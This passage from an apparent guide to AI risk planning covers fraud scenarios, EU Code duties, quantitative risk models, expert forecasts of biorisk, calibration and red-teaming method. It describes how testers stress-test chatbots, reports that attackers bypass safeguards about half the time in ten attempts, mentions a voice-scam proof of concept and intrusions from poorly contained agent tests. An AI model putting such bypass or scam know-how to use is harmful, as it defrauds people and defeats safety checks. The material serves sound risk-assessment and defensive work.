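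These invented numbers lead to questions that might never come up in a forward story, such as whether a phone company could notice 870 simultaneous calls with the same pattern, or whether banks could recognise 500 accounts that all began receiving money from strangers on the same Saturday. The method's weakness is that people tend to stop at the first route they find, so it helps to ask for a second route that shares as few steps as possible with the first.

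Near misses provide more realistic starting points. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received a call from someone imitating the voice of Benedetto Vigna, the company's chief executive. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Nobody lost money, so the case would be easy to overlook in an incident database.

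The planner changes one fact about the case at a time and asks whether the outcome would have been worse. For example, the executive might not have thought to ask a personal question. The criminals might have read his messages and known the answer. They might have called a new employee who had never spoken to Vigna and so had no shared memory to ask about. Each change suggests something to study, such as how well personal questions work once criminals have access to private messages. If the planner changes several facts at once, the story soon has little to do with the original event and is no better supported than an invented one.

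### Progress to 2030

The fraud scenarios leave open how capable AI systems will be. Bengio and colleagues consider several paths to 2030 plausible. Progress could continue at its current rate, slow or level off (for example, because developers run short of data or energy), or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

These scenarios describe capabilities, and the amount of harm need not follow the same path. Impersonation fraud could grow for years after progress stopped because existing tools became cheaper and easier to use. GPT-2's history suggests that such changes matter a great deal. If progress continued at its current rate, criminals might automate the research on each victim as well as the call.

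The planner can check each project against all these paths. The value of an hour's delay before a large payment depends little on how good the fake is, so research on delays would probably stay useful if AI progress accelerates, while a voice detector trained on today's systems might not. If the foundation still wants a detector, it could fund the work in six-month stages and stop if new systems defeat the detector.

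### Scenarios written by the public and by language models

Researchers usually ask experts to imagine the future, and experts overlook things. Kieslich and colleagues instead asked people in the European Union to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time. In August and September 2023 they collected 156 stories through an online survey, 52 each from news consumers, technology developers and content creators such as journalists and copywriters. They removed 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed several signs of being written by AI or in a hurry, leaving 119.

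The stories contained 50 specific harms in ten themes. Poorer journalism and economic damage were the most common themes, and people's roles affected what they noticed. News consumers wrote most about mental health and other effects on well-being, while developers were the main group to raise security problems. Some Polish participants connected AI disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine. Nobody mentioned AI's environmental harm, which experts often list. The instructions had directed attention to the news, so this omission may reflect the task as much as the writers' own concerns.

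Of the 119 writers, 106 identified as White and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. The study therefore left out many of the people experts also tend to overlook. Kieslich and colleagues add that nobody has checked whether the stories are technically, legally or socially plausible. The 50 harms are best used as leads for further work.

A second study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), asked people in the United States to describe either good or bad effects of personal chatbots, and analysed 106 stories. Forty-seven stories described benefits to individuals and 40 described harms to them. Five described benefits to society as a whole and 26 described harms to it. A planner who asked people only about their own lives would get a more positive picture than one who also asked about society.

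Fifty-nine per cent of White participants described undesirable effects, compared with 44% of the others. This was the only statistically significant association with participants' backgrounds or attitudes, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory because the sample was too small for the statistical model. The finding is not enough to conclude that one group worries more about chatbots in general.

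In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used the 50 harms from the news study to test Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires certain AI-generated content to be labelled. They had GPT-4 write stories about each harm, set in the United States in 2029, and then rewrite each story as though Article 50 had come into force. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm. They kept 117 pairs of original and rewritten stories, covering 39 of the 50 harms, and 234 people in the United States rated them.

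The original stories had an average severity of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rewritten versions scored 0.38 lower. Raters saw significant improvements in areas such as jobs and well-being, but not in education, security or social cohesion. The education and security results each came from only six pairs of stories, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect in those two areas.

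These scores measure how people reacted to stories, and GPT-4 had generated the law's effects in each one. In one original story, a fabricated scandal forced a political candidate out of a race. In the rewritten version, the scandal carried an "AI-generated" label, and readers all paid attention to the fact-checkers. Raters could reasonably find that outcome less severe without knowing whether real readers would behave that way. Some participants in the earlier news study had pointed out that malicious people would ignore a labelling law, as the fraud gang with the machine caller certainly would.

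GPT-4's stories also left out some kinds of harm. When Barnett and colleagues asked it only for stories about well-being, nine in ten concerned mental harm and none concerned physical harm. Even with specific instructions, it failed to produce usable stories about discrimination. Planners can use a language model to write variations with little effort, but they should give it a list of harms from other sources and check what is missing from the results.

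### Scenario duties in the EU Code

Some AI companies have promised to write risk scenarios. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". This legal term covers risks that are specific to the most powerful models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. It can therefore include a single catastrophic attack, unlike "systemic harm" in this reference.

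Under Measure 2.1, a company that signs the code must compile a list of risks that could come from its model. It has to consider information about similar models, serious incidents and near misses. It then analyses the nature and sources of these risks to decide which are systemic. Four risks must always be included, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, lists them:

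- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires the company to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk and lets it decide how many to write and in how much detail. Measure 3.3 requires it to model the risk based on those scenarios. The glossary defines this modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, and notes that it is often called threat modelling. The code sets separate requirements for forecasts, under which the company must estimate the risk's probability and severity and when a future model will reach a higher level of risk.

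When a company tests its model for misuse, it must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in its scenarios. A scenario with a lone amateur therefore permits a weaker test than one with a well-funded criminal group. A company may also skip outside evaluation of a model for a particular risk if the model is similar to one already considered safe. One condition is that the company foresees no materially different scenario, which gives it some reason not to imagine new ones. Benchmark scores and other evidence must also support the exemption.

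These duties probably won't cover every harm from generative AI. A gang that clones voices with a small specialised model is probably outside the chapter, even if it defrauds thousands of people. Planners can't count on regulators to fill the gap either. The independent experts who led the drafting warned in 2025 that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for monitoring the frontier of AI development, and recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

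### How a good story can mislead

People easily mistake vivid detail for probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be broken off. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Scenario exercises can encourage the same mistake. In the news study, Kieslich and colleagues offered a bonus for the best stories, judged partly on creativity and specific detail. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but it makes the stories seem more likely than they are. As a check, one person can reduce a scenario to its basic steps, and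 someone who has not read the full version can then judge how likely those steps are.

Many scenarios also assume that nobody reacts. If cheap fakes cost families hundreds of euros each, banks and governments would probably not keep weak checks for five years. In Britain, the payments regulator has required firms to reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud since October 2024, which gives firms a reason to stop it. The period of cheap fakes and weak checks may therefore last only a year or two, and the planner should ask how much damage could happen before the response takes effect. To find missing reactions, the planner asks at each step in the chain who would notice, what they would do and how long it would take. This includes the criminals, who will respond to whatever the banks do. Members of the public can help identify reactions. Many participants in the news study included protests,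 new laws or better fact-checking in their stories, although the task had not asked for remedies.

A storyline can also be too convenient for its author. The criminals never make a mistake, or the proposed remedy works perfectly, as the labels did in the rewritten story about the candidate. A researcher who wants money for a voice detector may not notice that the scenario includes no cheaper way to stop the fraud. Someone with no stake in the project should therefore write two rival versions, one where the remedy fails and one where a simple measure makes it unnecessary. In the fraud example, the mother might hang up and call her daughter. If the planner can't explain why that would rarely happen, the foundation should pay for research on calling back before it pays for a detector.

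## Estimating how likely, how severe and how soon

Once a scenario has definite steps, a planner can assign numbers to them. Many of the numbers will be guesses at first, but even guesses can show which step contributes most to the damage and which one researchers know least about.

### A risk model with three inputs

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often somebody sets off a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm results. For fraud, these are the number of attempts a year, the share that succeed and the average loss per success.

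Suppose criminals phone company finance staff, pose as the chief executive and ask for an urgent transfer. In this invented example, they make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such years, is $4 million. With cloned voices, they make 2,000 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the expected loss to $12 million.

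If only the number of attempts had changed, the loss would have risen from $4 million to $8 million. If only the success rate had changed, it would have risen to $6 million. Separately, these changes explain $6 million of the $8 million increase. The remaining $2 million comes from both together, because the extra 1,000 calls also succeed more often. Splitting it equally attributes $5 million to the number of calls and $3 million to their success rate. A limit on automated calls would address the number of calls, while training for finance staff would address the success rate.

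To decide what to measure first, the planner gives each input a plausible range and varies one input at a time, keeping the others at their central values. The ranges below are also invented.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Resulting yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 1,500 to 3,000 | $9 million to $18 million |
| Success rate | 3% | 1% to 6% | $4 million to $24 million |
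| Loss per success | $200,000 | $150,000 to $250,000 | $9 million to $15 million |

The success rate creates the most uncertainty, so it is the natural thing to measure. Researchers could make 1,000 test calls to staff at companies that agree to take part. If 30 people tried to send the money, the plausible success rate would narrow to roughly 2% to 4%, and the plausible loss to between $8 million and $16 million.

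Changing one input at a time hides any connection between inputs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that AI capabilities tend to improve together, yet most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. For example, two futures might be equally likely, one with 1,000 attempts and a 2% success rate, the other with 3,000 attempts and a 4% success rate. Using the average number of attempts (2,000) and the average success rate (3%) again gives $12 million. But the two futures would cost $4 million and $24 million, an average of $14 million. Adding every such connection to a model soon becomes impractical, since ten inputs form 45 pairs.

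*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind for cyberattacks. The models split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Language models playing the part of experts gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans did, with narrower ranges, though narrower ranges are not evidence of greater accuracy. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

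### How a Delphi study works

When planners have too little data for an input, they often ask experts. In a Delphi study, the experts first answer alone and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. This can continue for several rounds.

Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor. The rounds also expose misunderstandings. If one expert gives a harm a 40% chance because she counted attempted attacks, while the others counted only successful ones, she will probably notice when she reads their reasons. However, experts may change their estimates just to match the group, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the answer is right.

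*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that an MIT project ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries and covered the 24 risk categories of MIT's AI Risk Repository. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

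The estimates cover two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With mitigations, both fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were at least 5%.

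The fall does not show which safeguards would work. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario briefly to avoid influencing the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### Who answered, how the answers were averaged, and what "catastrophic" meant

Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey. Other experts volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues note that people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer three rounds of questions about it, and that the experts, who each rated only the risks in their own field, may take those risks more seriously than outsiders do. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

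The published percentages are means, which a few high answers can raise considerably. If eight of ten experts say 1% and two say 50%, the mean is 10.8% but the median is 1%. The mean is a reasonable summary for a planner who doesn't know which expert is right, but it doesn't describe what a typical expert believes. The difference matters here because the panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

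Wording may matter even more. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as global democratic collapse. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Luca Righetti, treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, which would make the death threshold more than 80 times as severe as the financial one. Hurricane Katrina alone caused over $100 billion in damage in 2005, so an expert could expect an AI "catastrophe" under this definition without expecting anything most people would call catastrophic.

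The scale also has no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. "Severe" harm ends at $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the same word for much larger harms, those that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, the estimated probabilities ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, according to Saeri and colleagues. The definition alone could account for much of the difference between these figures and the Delphi study's.

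A heading on the project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, although the text beneath it attributes the figure to the experts. The paper, however, describes the values as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and a planner who quotes the study should describe them the same way.

### Eighteen risks at 10%

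If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9^18, or 15%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Even with mitigations, 24 independent risks at 5% each would give a 71% chance of at least one.

The risks are unlikely to be independent. Some categories overlap, so a biological attack planned with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The risks also share causes. If companies race to release unsafe systems, for instance, several other risks rise together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

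An invented example shows how much a common cause can change the result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be very dangerous, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 46% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, each has a 1% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 33%, compared with 85% if the risks were independent. In the very dangerous future, about eight of the risks would cause a catastrophe. A common cause therefore makes it less likely that any catastrophe happens but makes the outcome much worse if one does, which makes research on common causes more valuable.

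The 85% figure is therefore a poor forecast, but it is useful for checking whether the experts' answers are consistent. If they think it is absurdly high, they must believe either that the risks overlap heavily or that some of their individual estimates are too high. A later study could ask them directly for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological harm

A narrower question leaves less room for different interpretations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how the answer would change if AI gained certain abilities.

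The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

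A constant risk of 1.5% a year would amount to about 7% over five years. The Delphi panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks was much higher, at 21%, but its category was broader and a financial loss alone could meet its threshold. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the groups disagreed about epidemics.

Righetti's report models a similar risk, an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. It assumes that AI lets an additional 10% of science graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. One version estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Another, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Reviewers of the report arrived at similar figures. The report also roughly agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute study, but this is not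 independent confirmation, because Righetti co-wrote that study and both draw on expert judgement.

### One forecast too low, another too high

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk five times the baseline.

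A later trial gave a reason to take them less literally. Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

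| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, did best here and the virologists did worst, but the groups were too small to firmly conclude which kind of expertise matters more.

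With groups of similar size, the actual percentages amount to about five successes in one group and four in the other. The trial can't rule out a small benefit from AI, but a 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test about laboratory work and overestimated how much it would help a beginner do that work. A planner who knew only about the first mistake might raise every estimate of risk, including some that were already too high. It is safer to forecast a model's abilities separately from their effect on people.

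Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so conformity may explain some of the convergence.

The missed date also shows why a single year is a poor way to forecast timing. It is better to ask for the years by which an ability has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Suppose the answers are 2028, 2032 and 2042. A five-year project that starts in 2027 would finish in 2032, when the ability already has an even chance of existing. A planner who saw only the most likely year might think the project would finish in time.

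### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. A weather forecaster can check this within a year or so by comparing daily predictions of rain with the weather. Rare harms give forecasters far fewer results to check. If the risk of a major human-caused epidemic were 0.3% a year, it would take about 1,000 years without one for the chance of such a long gap to fall below 5%. At 1.5% a year, it would take about 200 years. A few years without an epidemic therefore can't show which estimate is closer.

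A forecaster's success on ordinary questions doesn't show that their estimates for very unlikely events are accurate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1% and so would greatly exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger. They calculate that if the events' true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster had the better Brier score.

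That number depends on the mix of events, because very few of them would be rare enough for the two forecasters to disagree. A test of only one-in-a-million events would reveal the second forecaster's exaggeration much sooner. If the 1% figures were right, about ten out of 1,000 such events should happen, but almost certainly none would. Exaggeration can be detected this way in principle, but nobody has forecasts for 1,000 comparable AI catastrophes to check.

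Researchers can still check parts of a forecast without waiting for an epidemic. Parry and colleagues, for example, compared predictions about a laboratory trial with its result. The 15 people who predicted the trial best had originally given a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. This is only a modest reason to favour the lower figure, because someone who is good at predicting how novices will perform may still be wrong about how many terrorists will try.

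### The dispute over AI risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor use the problem of calibration in a broader argument against basing public policy on estimates of existential risk, by which they mainly mean the risk that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can justify a probability with data on thousands of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of a large asteroid impact from physics and the record of smaller ones. Forecasters of human extinction have neither similar cases nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call their estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

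Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Few changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert estimated a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that even the lower estimate is too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the field. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes the public an explanation, and that a guess is not an adequate explanation.

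The main reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anybody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would halve the chance of a $10 billion disaster. The safeguard is worth its price only if the disaster has at least a 0.2% chance of happening each year. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. A reader's comment under the essay adds that if the estimates are so unreliable, they can't support confidence that strict policies are unnecessary either.

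The reply is right that officials can't avoid making a judgement, but that doesn't make a panel's number any more accurate. The 0.2% in the example comes from the costs and the effect of the safeguard, so no expert had to guess it. The official still has to decide whether the true risk is above or below 0.2%, and for human extinction there may be no good way to tell.

The objection also has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts can help private decision-makers, and they support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check. Their argument hardly applies to the model of fake calls to finance staff, because forecasters can learn from past fraud cases. It applies more strongly to forecasts of a global catastrophe caused by AI. It is also a weaker argument against funding research than against restricting what people may do.

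Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. That is good advice for cheap measures, but it would exclude expensive ones that are worthwhile only if the risk is high, and nobody can be sure those will never be needed.

### When a range or a threshold is enough

In the finance-staff example, varying one input at a time gave yearly losses between $4 million and $24 million. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would prevent half the losses. It pays for itself if yearly losses exceed $4 million, so the company association considering it can go ahead without a more exact figure. If the safeguard cost $6 million, the threshold would be $12 million, near the middle of the range. Measuring the success rate could then change the decision, so the test calls would be worth paying for.

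A range also represents experts' views more accurately than a single number when their answers differ by a factor of 100 or more. Before Parry and colleagues' forecasters learned the trial's results, a quarter of them put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. A single estimate of "about 0.3%" would hide that disagreement. A range is useful only if readers know what it covers, because the middle half of a group's answers is not the same as a range with a 50% chance of containing the truth.

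A funder can sometimes choose between measures without knowing the total damage. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give different estimates of the total and still rank the same measure first for reducing it. For example, one model of the fake calls might predict losses of $5 million and another $50 million, while both show that a compulsory call back to the chief executive prevents more fraud than voice-detection software.

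Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release requires stronger evidence, because total harm has to be below a limit. Risk models usually cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so many may give only a lower bound, as Jackson and colleagues report. If the harm from three modelled kinds of attack already exceeds the limit, the developer has reason to stop, but even if it doesn't, attacks nobody modelled might still take the total above the limit.

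## Testing present systems for signs of future harm

Planners can replace some of the guesses in a risk model with measurements of existing AI systems. For impersonation fraud, they can test whether a voice assistant will pose as somebody's daughter, and how many volunteers believe it. They can't test the systems of 2031, so they also have to judge how well today's results apply to later models.

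### Four kinds of test

Researchers have four main methods, and each answers a different question.

| Method | Question | Example for impersonation fraud | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Can testers make the system fail or cause harm, and how? | Testers try to get a voice assistant to pose as a relative in trouble | How often this happens in ordinary use |
| Capability evaluation | Can the model do a task that matters to the harm? | The model plays a relative in 200 scripted calls, and judges rate each one | Whether criminals could make use of the ability |
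| Uplift trial | Do people succeed more often with AI than with other tools? | Half the volunteers get the model, half get ordinary tools, and both groups try to fool people who have agreed to take part | Whether criminals would behave like the volunteers |
| Field study | What happens when people use the system in real life? | Researchers compare fraud losses before and after a calling service goes on sale | How far AI caused the change, unless there is a good comparison group |

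Capability evaluations and uplift trials answer different questions, which are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a capability evaluation of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine biology experiments. A high score would show that an agent can interpret the data, but only an uplift trial could show whether a beginner could run the experiment with the agent's help.

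*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes such a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees who had never worked in a wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living samples, tried to make bacteria produce a small protein. The paper counts uplift as real only if AI makes a beginner competent, a stricter test than whether AI helps at all. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, the rate triples, but 97 in 100 beginners still fail. A planner estimating how many people could cause a harm therefore needs both percentages as well as the ratio.

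Field evidence often arrives last because people must first use a system for some time. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how researchers use AI. Researchers use it a lot, but it helps them less in the laboratory. This is useful evidence about professionals, but it doesn't show what a beginner or a criminal could do.

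### How to run a red-teaming exercise

The organisers first describe the harm precisely enough for testers to recognise it. A threat model provides this description for deliberate attacks, but testers should also look for harm that nobody intends. For a companion chatbot, the description might be "the chatbot discourages a lonely adult from seeing friends or family". If it were only "the chatbot is manipulative", testers would soon disagree about what counts.

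The organisers then choose the testers and decide what they can access. A psychologist, a security specialist and two people who have relied heavily on companion apps will probably try different things. They should test the finished app, including its memory of earlier conversations, because the model may behave differently without that memory. If criminals could remove the safeguards, some testers need a version without safeguards. Tests of AI agents need a sealed environment, since the 2026 intrusions began in poorly contained tests.

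The testers explore for a fixed time, perhaps 40 hours each. They start with ordinary conversations, then change one thing at a time, such as the user's mood, the language or the length of the conversation. They log everything they try, including attempts that cause no harm, so later readers can see which areas nobody examined.

When a tester finds a harmful answer, a colleague repeats the conversation from new accounts, because a chatbot can respond differently to the same words. Suppose the chatbot talks the user out of visiting her sister in 6 of 20 repetitions. The estimated failure rate is 30%, but with so few repetitions the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. The team grades severity separately, because a mildly discouraging remark in half of all conversations may do less damage than rare advice to cut off the whole family.

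The record should also include the number of attempts. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the first *International AI Safety Report*, reports that sophisticated attackers can still bypass safeguards about half the time when they get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, and a company that reported only single attempts could describe the same safeguards as 93% effective.

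Finally, the team turns the discovery into a test that others can repeat. For the companion chatbot, the team might write 50 conversations in which a user mentions a plan to see someone, and a rule for scoring the replies. Two people score a sample independently to check that the rule is clear. The set should include some cases where staying away is sensible, such as a visit to a violent former partner, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by recommending every visit. The team keeps some conversations secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass them, and runs the whole set on each new version.

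Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent exercises and the research literature and found that the meaning of "red-teaming" was often unclear. If a company announces only that it has red-teamed a model, outsiders can't tell whether five experts spent a month on it or one employee spent an afternoon. Feffer and Sinha consider red-teaming valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They also offer a bank of questions for planning an exercise.

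### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from this work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They recommend starting with the possible damage and working backwards, considering what a system can do and where people will use it. For example, the same language model poses a much greater risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction.

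Simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Testers also had to examine the whole product, because some weaknesses were in the ordinary software around the model. For example, testing only the model would have missed an outdated component in an application that processed video. The component had a well-known type of security flaw, which an attacker might have used to reach internal systems.

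In another operation, the team connected a language model to speech software and built a system that could conduct a scam by voice. Nobody had a benchmark for this. A benchmark compares many models on a harm that somebody has already defined, while red-teamers can discover a harm and help define it. The scam system was only a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how many people would fall for such a call.

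Microsoft's team automates much of its work with PyRIT, a free tool that generates test messages, runs attacks and scores the answers. This lets the team test more widely and repeat a test often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI scoring was less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, so they had human experts assess those answers. People also had to judge how a chatbot's reply might affect a user in distress. This kind of harm is harder to score than a security flaw, because people disagree about what counts as harmful and a model may not give the same answer twice.

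Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that most safety research assumes an attacker, although ordinary users can trigger harmful output by accident. They tested an image generator with descriptions that didn't mention gender, such as "a secretary" and "a boss", produced 50 images for each, and labelled the people's genders by hand.

The last lesson is that securing AI is never complete. The paper recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks cost more than they are worth. All the lessons come from Microsoft's own experience, without a controlled comparison of methods, so they are better evidence that certain weaknesses exist than that Microsoft's approach finds most of them.

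### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot 10,000 questions and gets no dangerous answers. If each answer has a probability *p* of being dangerous, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. If *p* were any higher, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. The approximate 95% upper bound on *p* is therefore 3/10,000, or 3/*n* for any large number *n* of tests with no dangerous answers.

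If people then use the chatbot a billion times, the developer's perfect test result is still consistent with up to 300,000 dangerous answers. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower this upper bound to one expected failure per billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests without a dangerous answer.

Tests can easily miss rare but important failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 questions has a 90% chance of missing it, yet the failure would happen about 10,000 times in a billion uses.

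The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use, but often they are neither. Testers may write 100 basic questions and have a language model reword each one 100 times. If the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, the developer has only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

Test questions also tend to differ from real use. Suppose 1% of real uses are very long conversations, which the test leaves out, and the chatbot fails in 1% of those. That adds 100,000 failures per billion uses, and no number of short test questions would reveal them. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they look for whatever the developer forgot to test, then share what works with each other. If an automated judge also misses half of all dangerous answers, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10,000, even when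 the other assumptions hold.

### Forecasting rare failures

A test that records only whether each answer was dangerous misses useful information. A question that has never produced a dangerous answer may still have a small chance of doing so, and that chance may vary between questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure these chances and use the highest to predict what will happen when many more people use the model.

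In an invented example with 1,000 questions, the tenth most dangerous question produces a harmful answer once in a million tries (10^−6), and the most dangerous does so once in 10,000 (10^−4). The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, between the worst 1 in 100 questions and the worst 1 in 1,000. The method assumes that it keeps falling by this factor with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst of 10,000 questions should then produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten most dangerous questions in the test.

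They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test questions to predict the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast as a warning, but it would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

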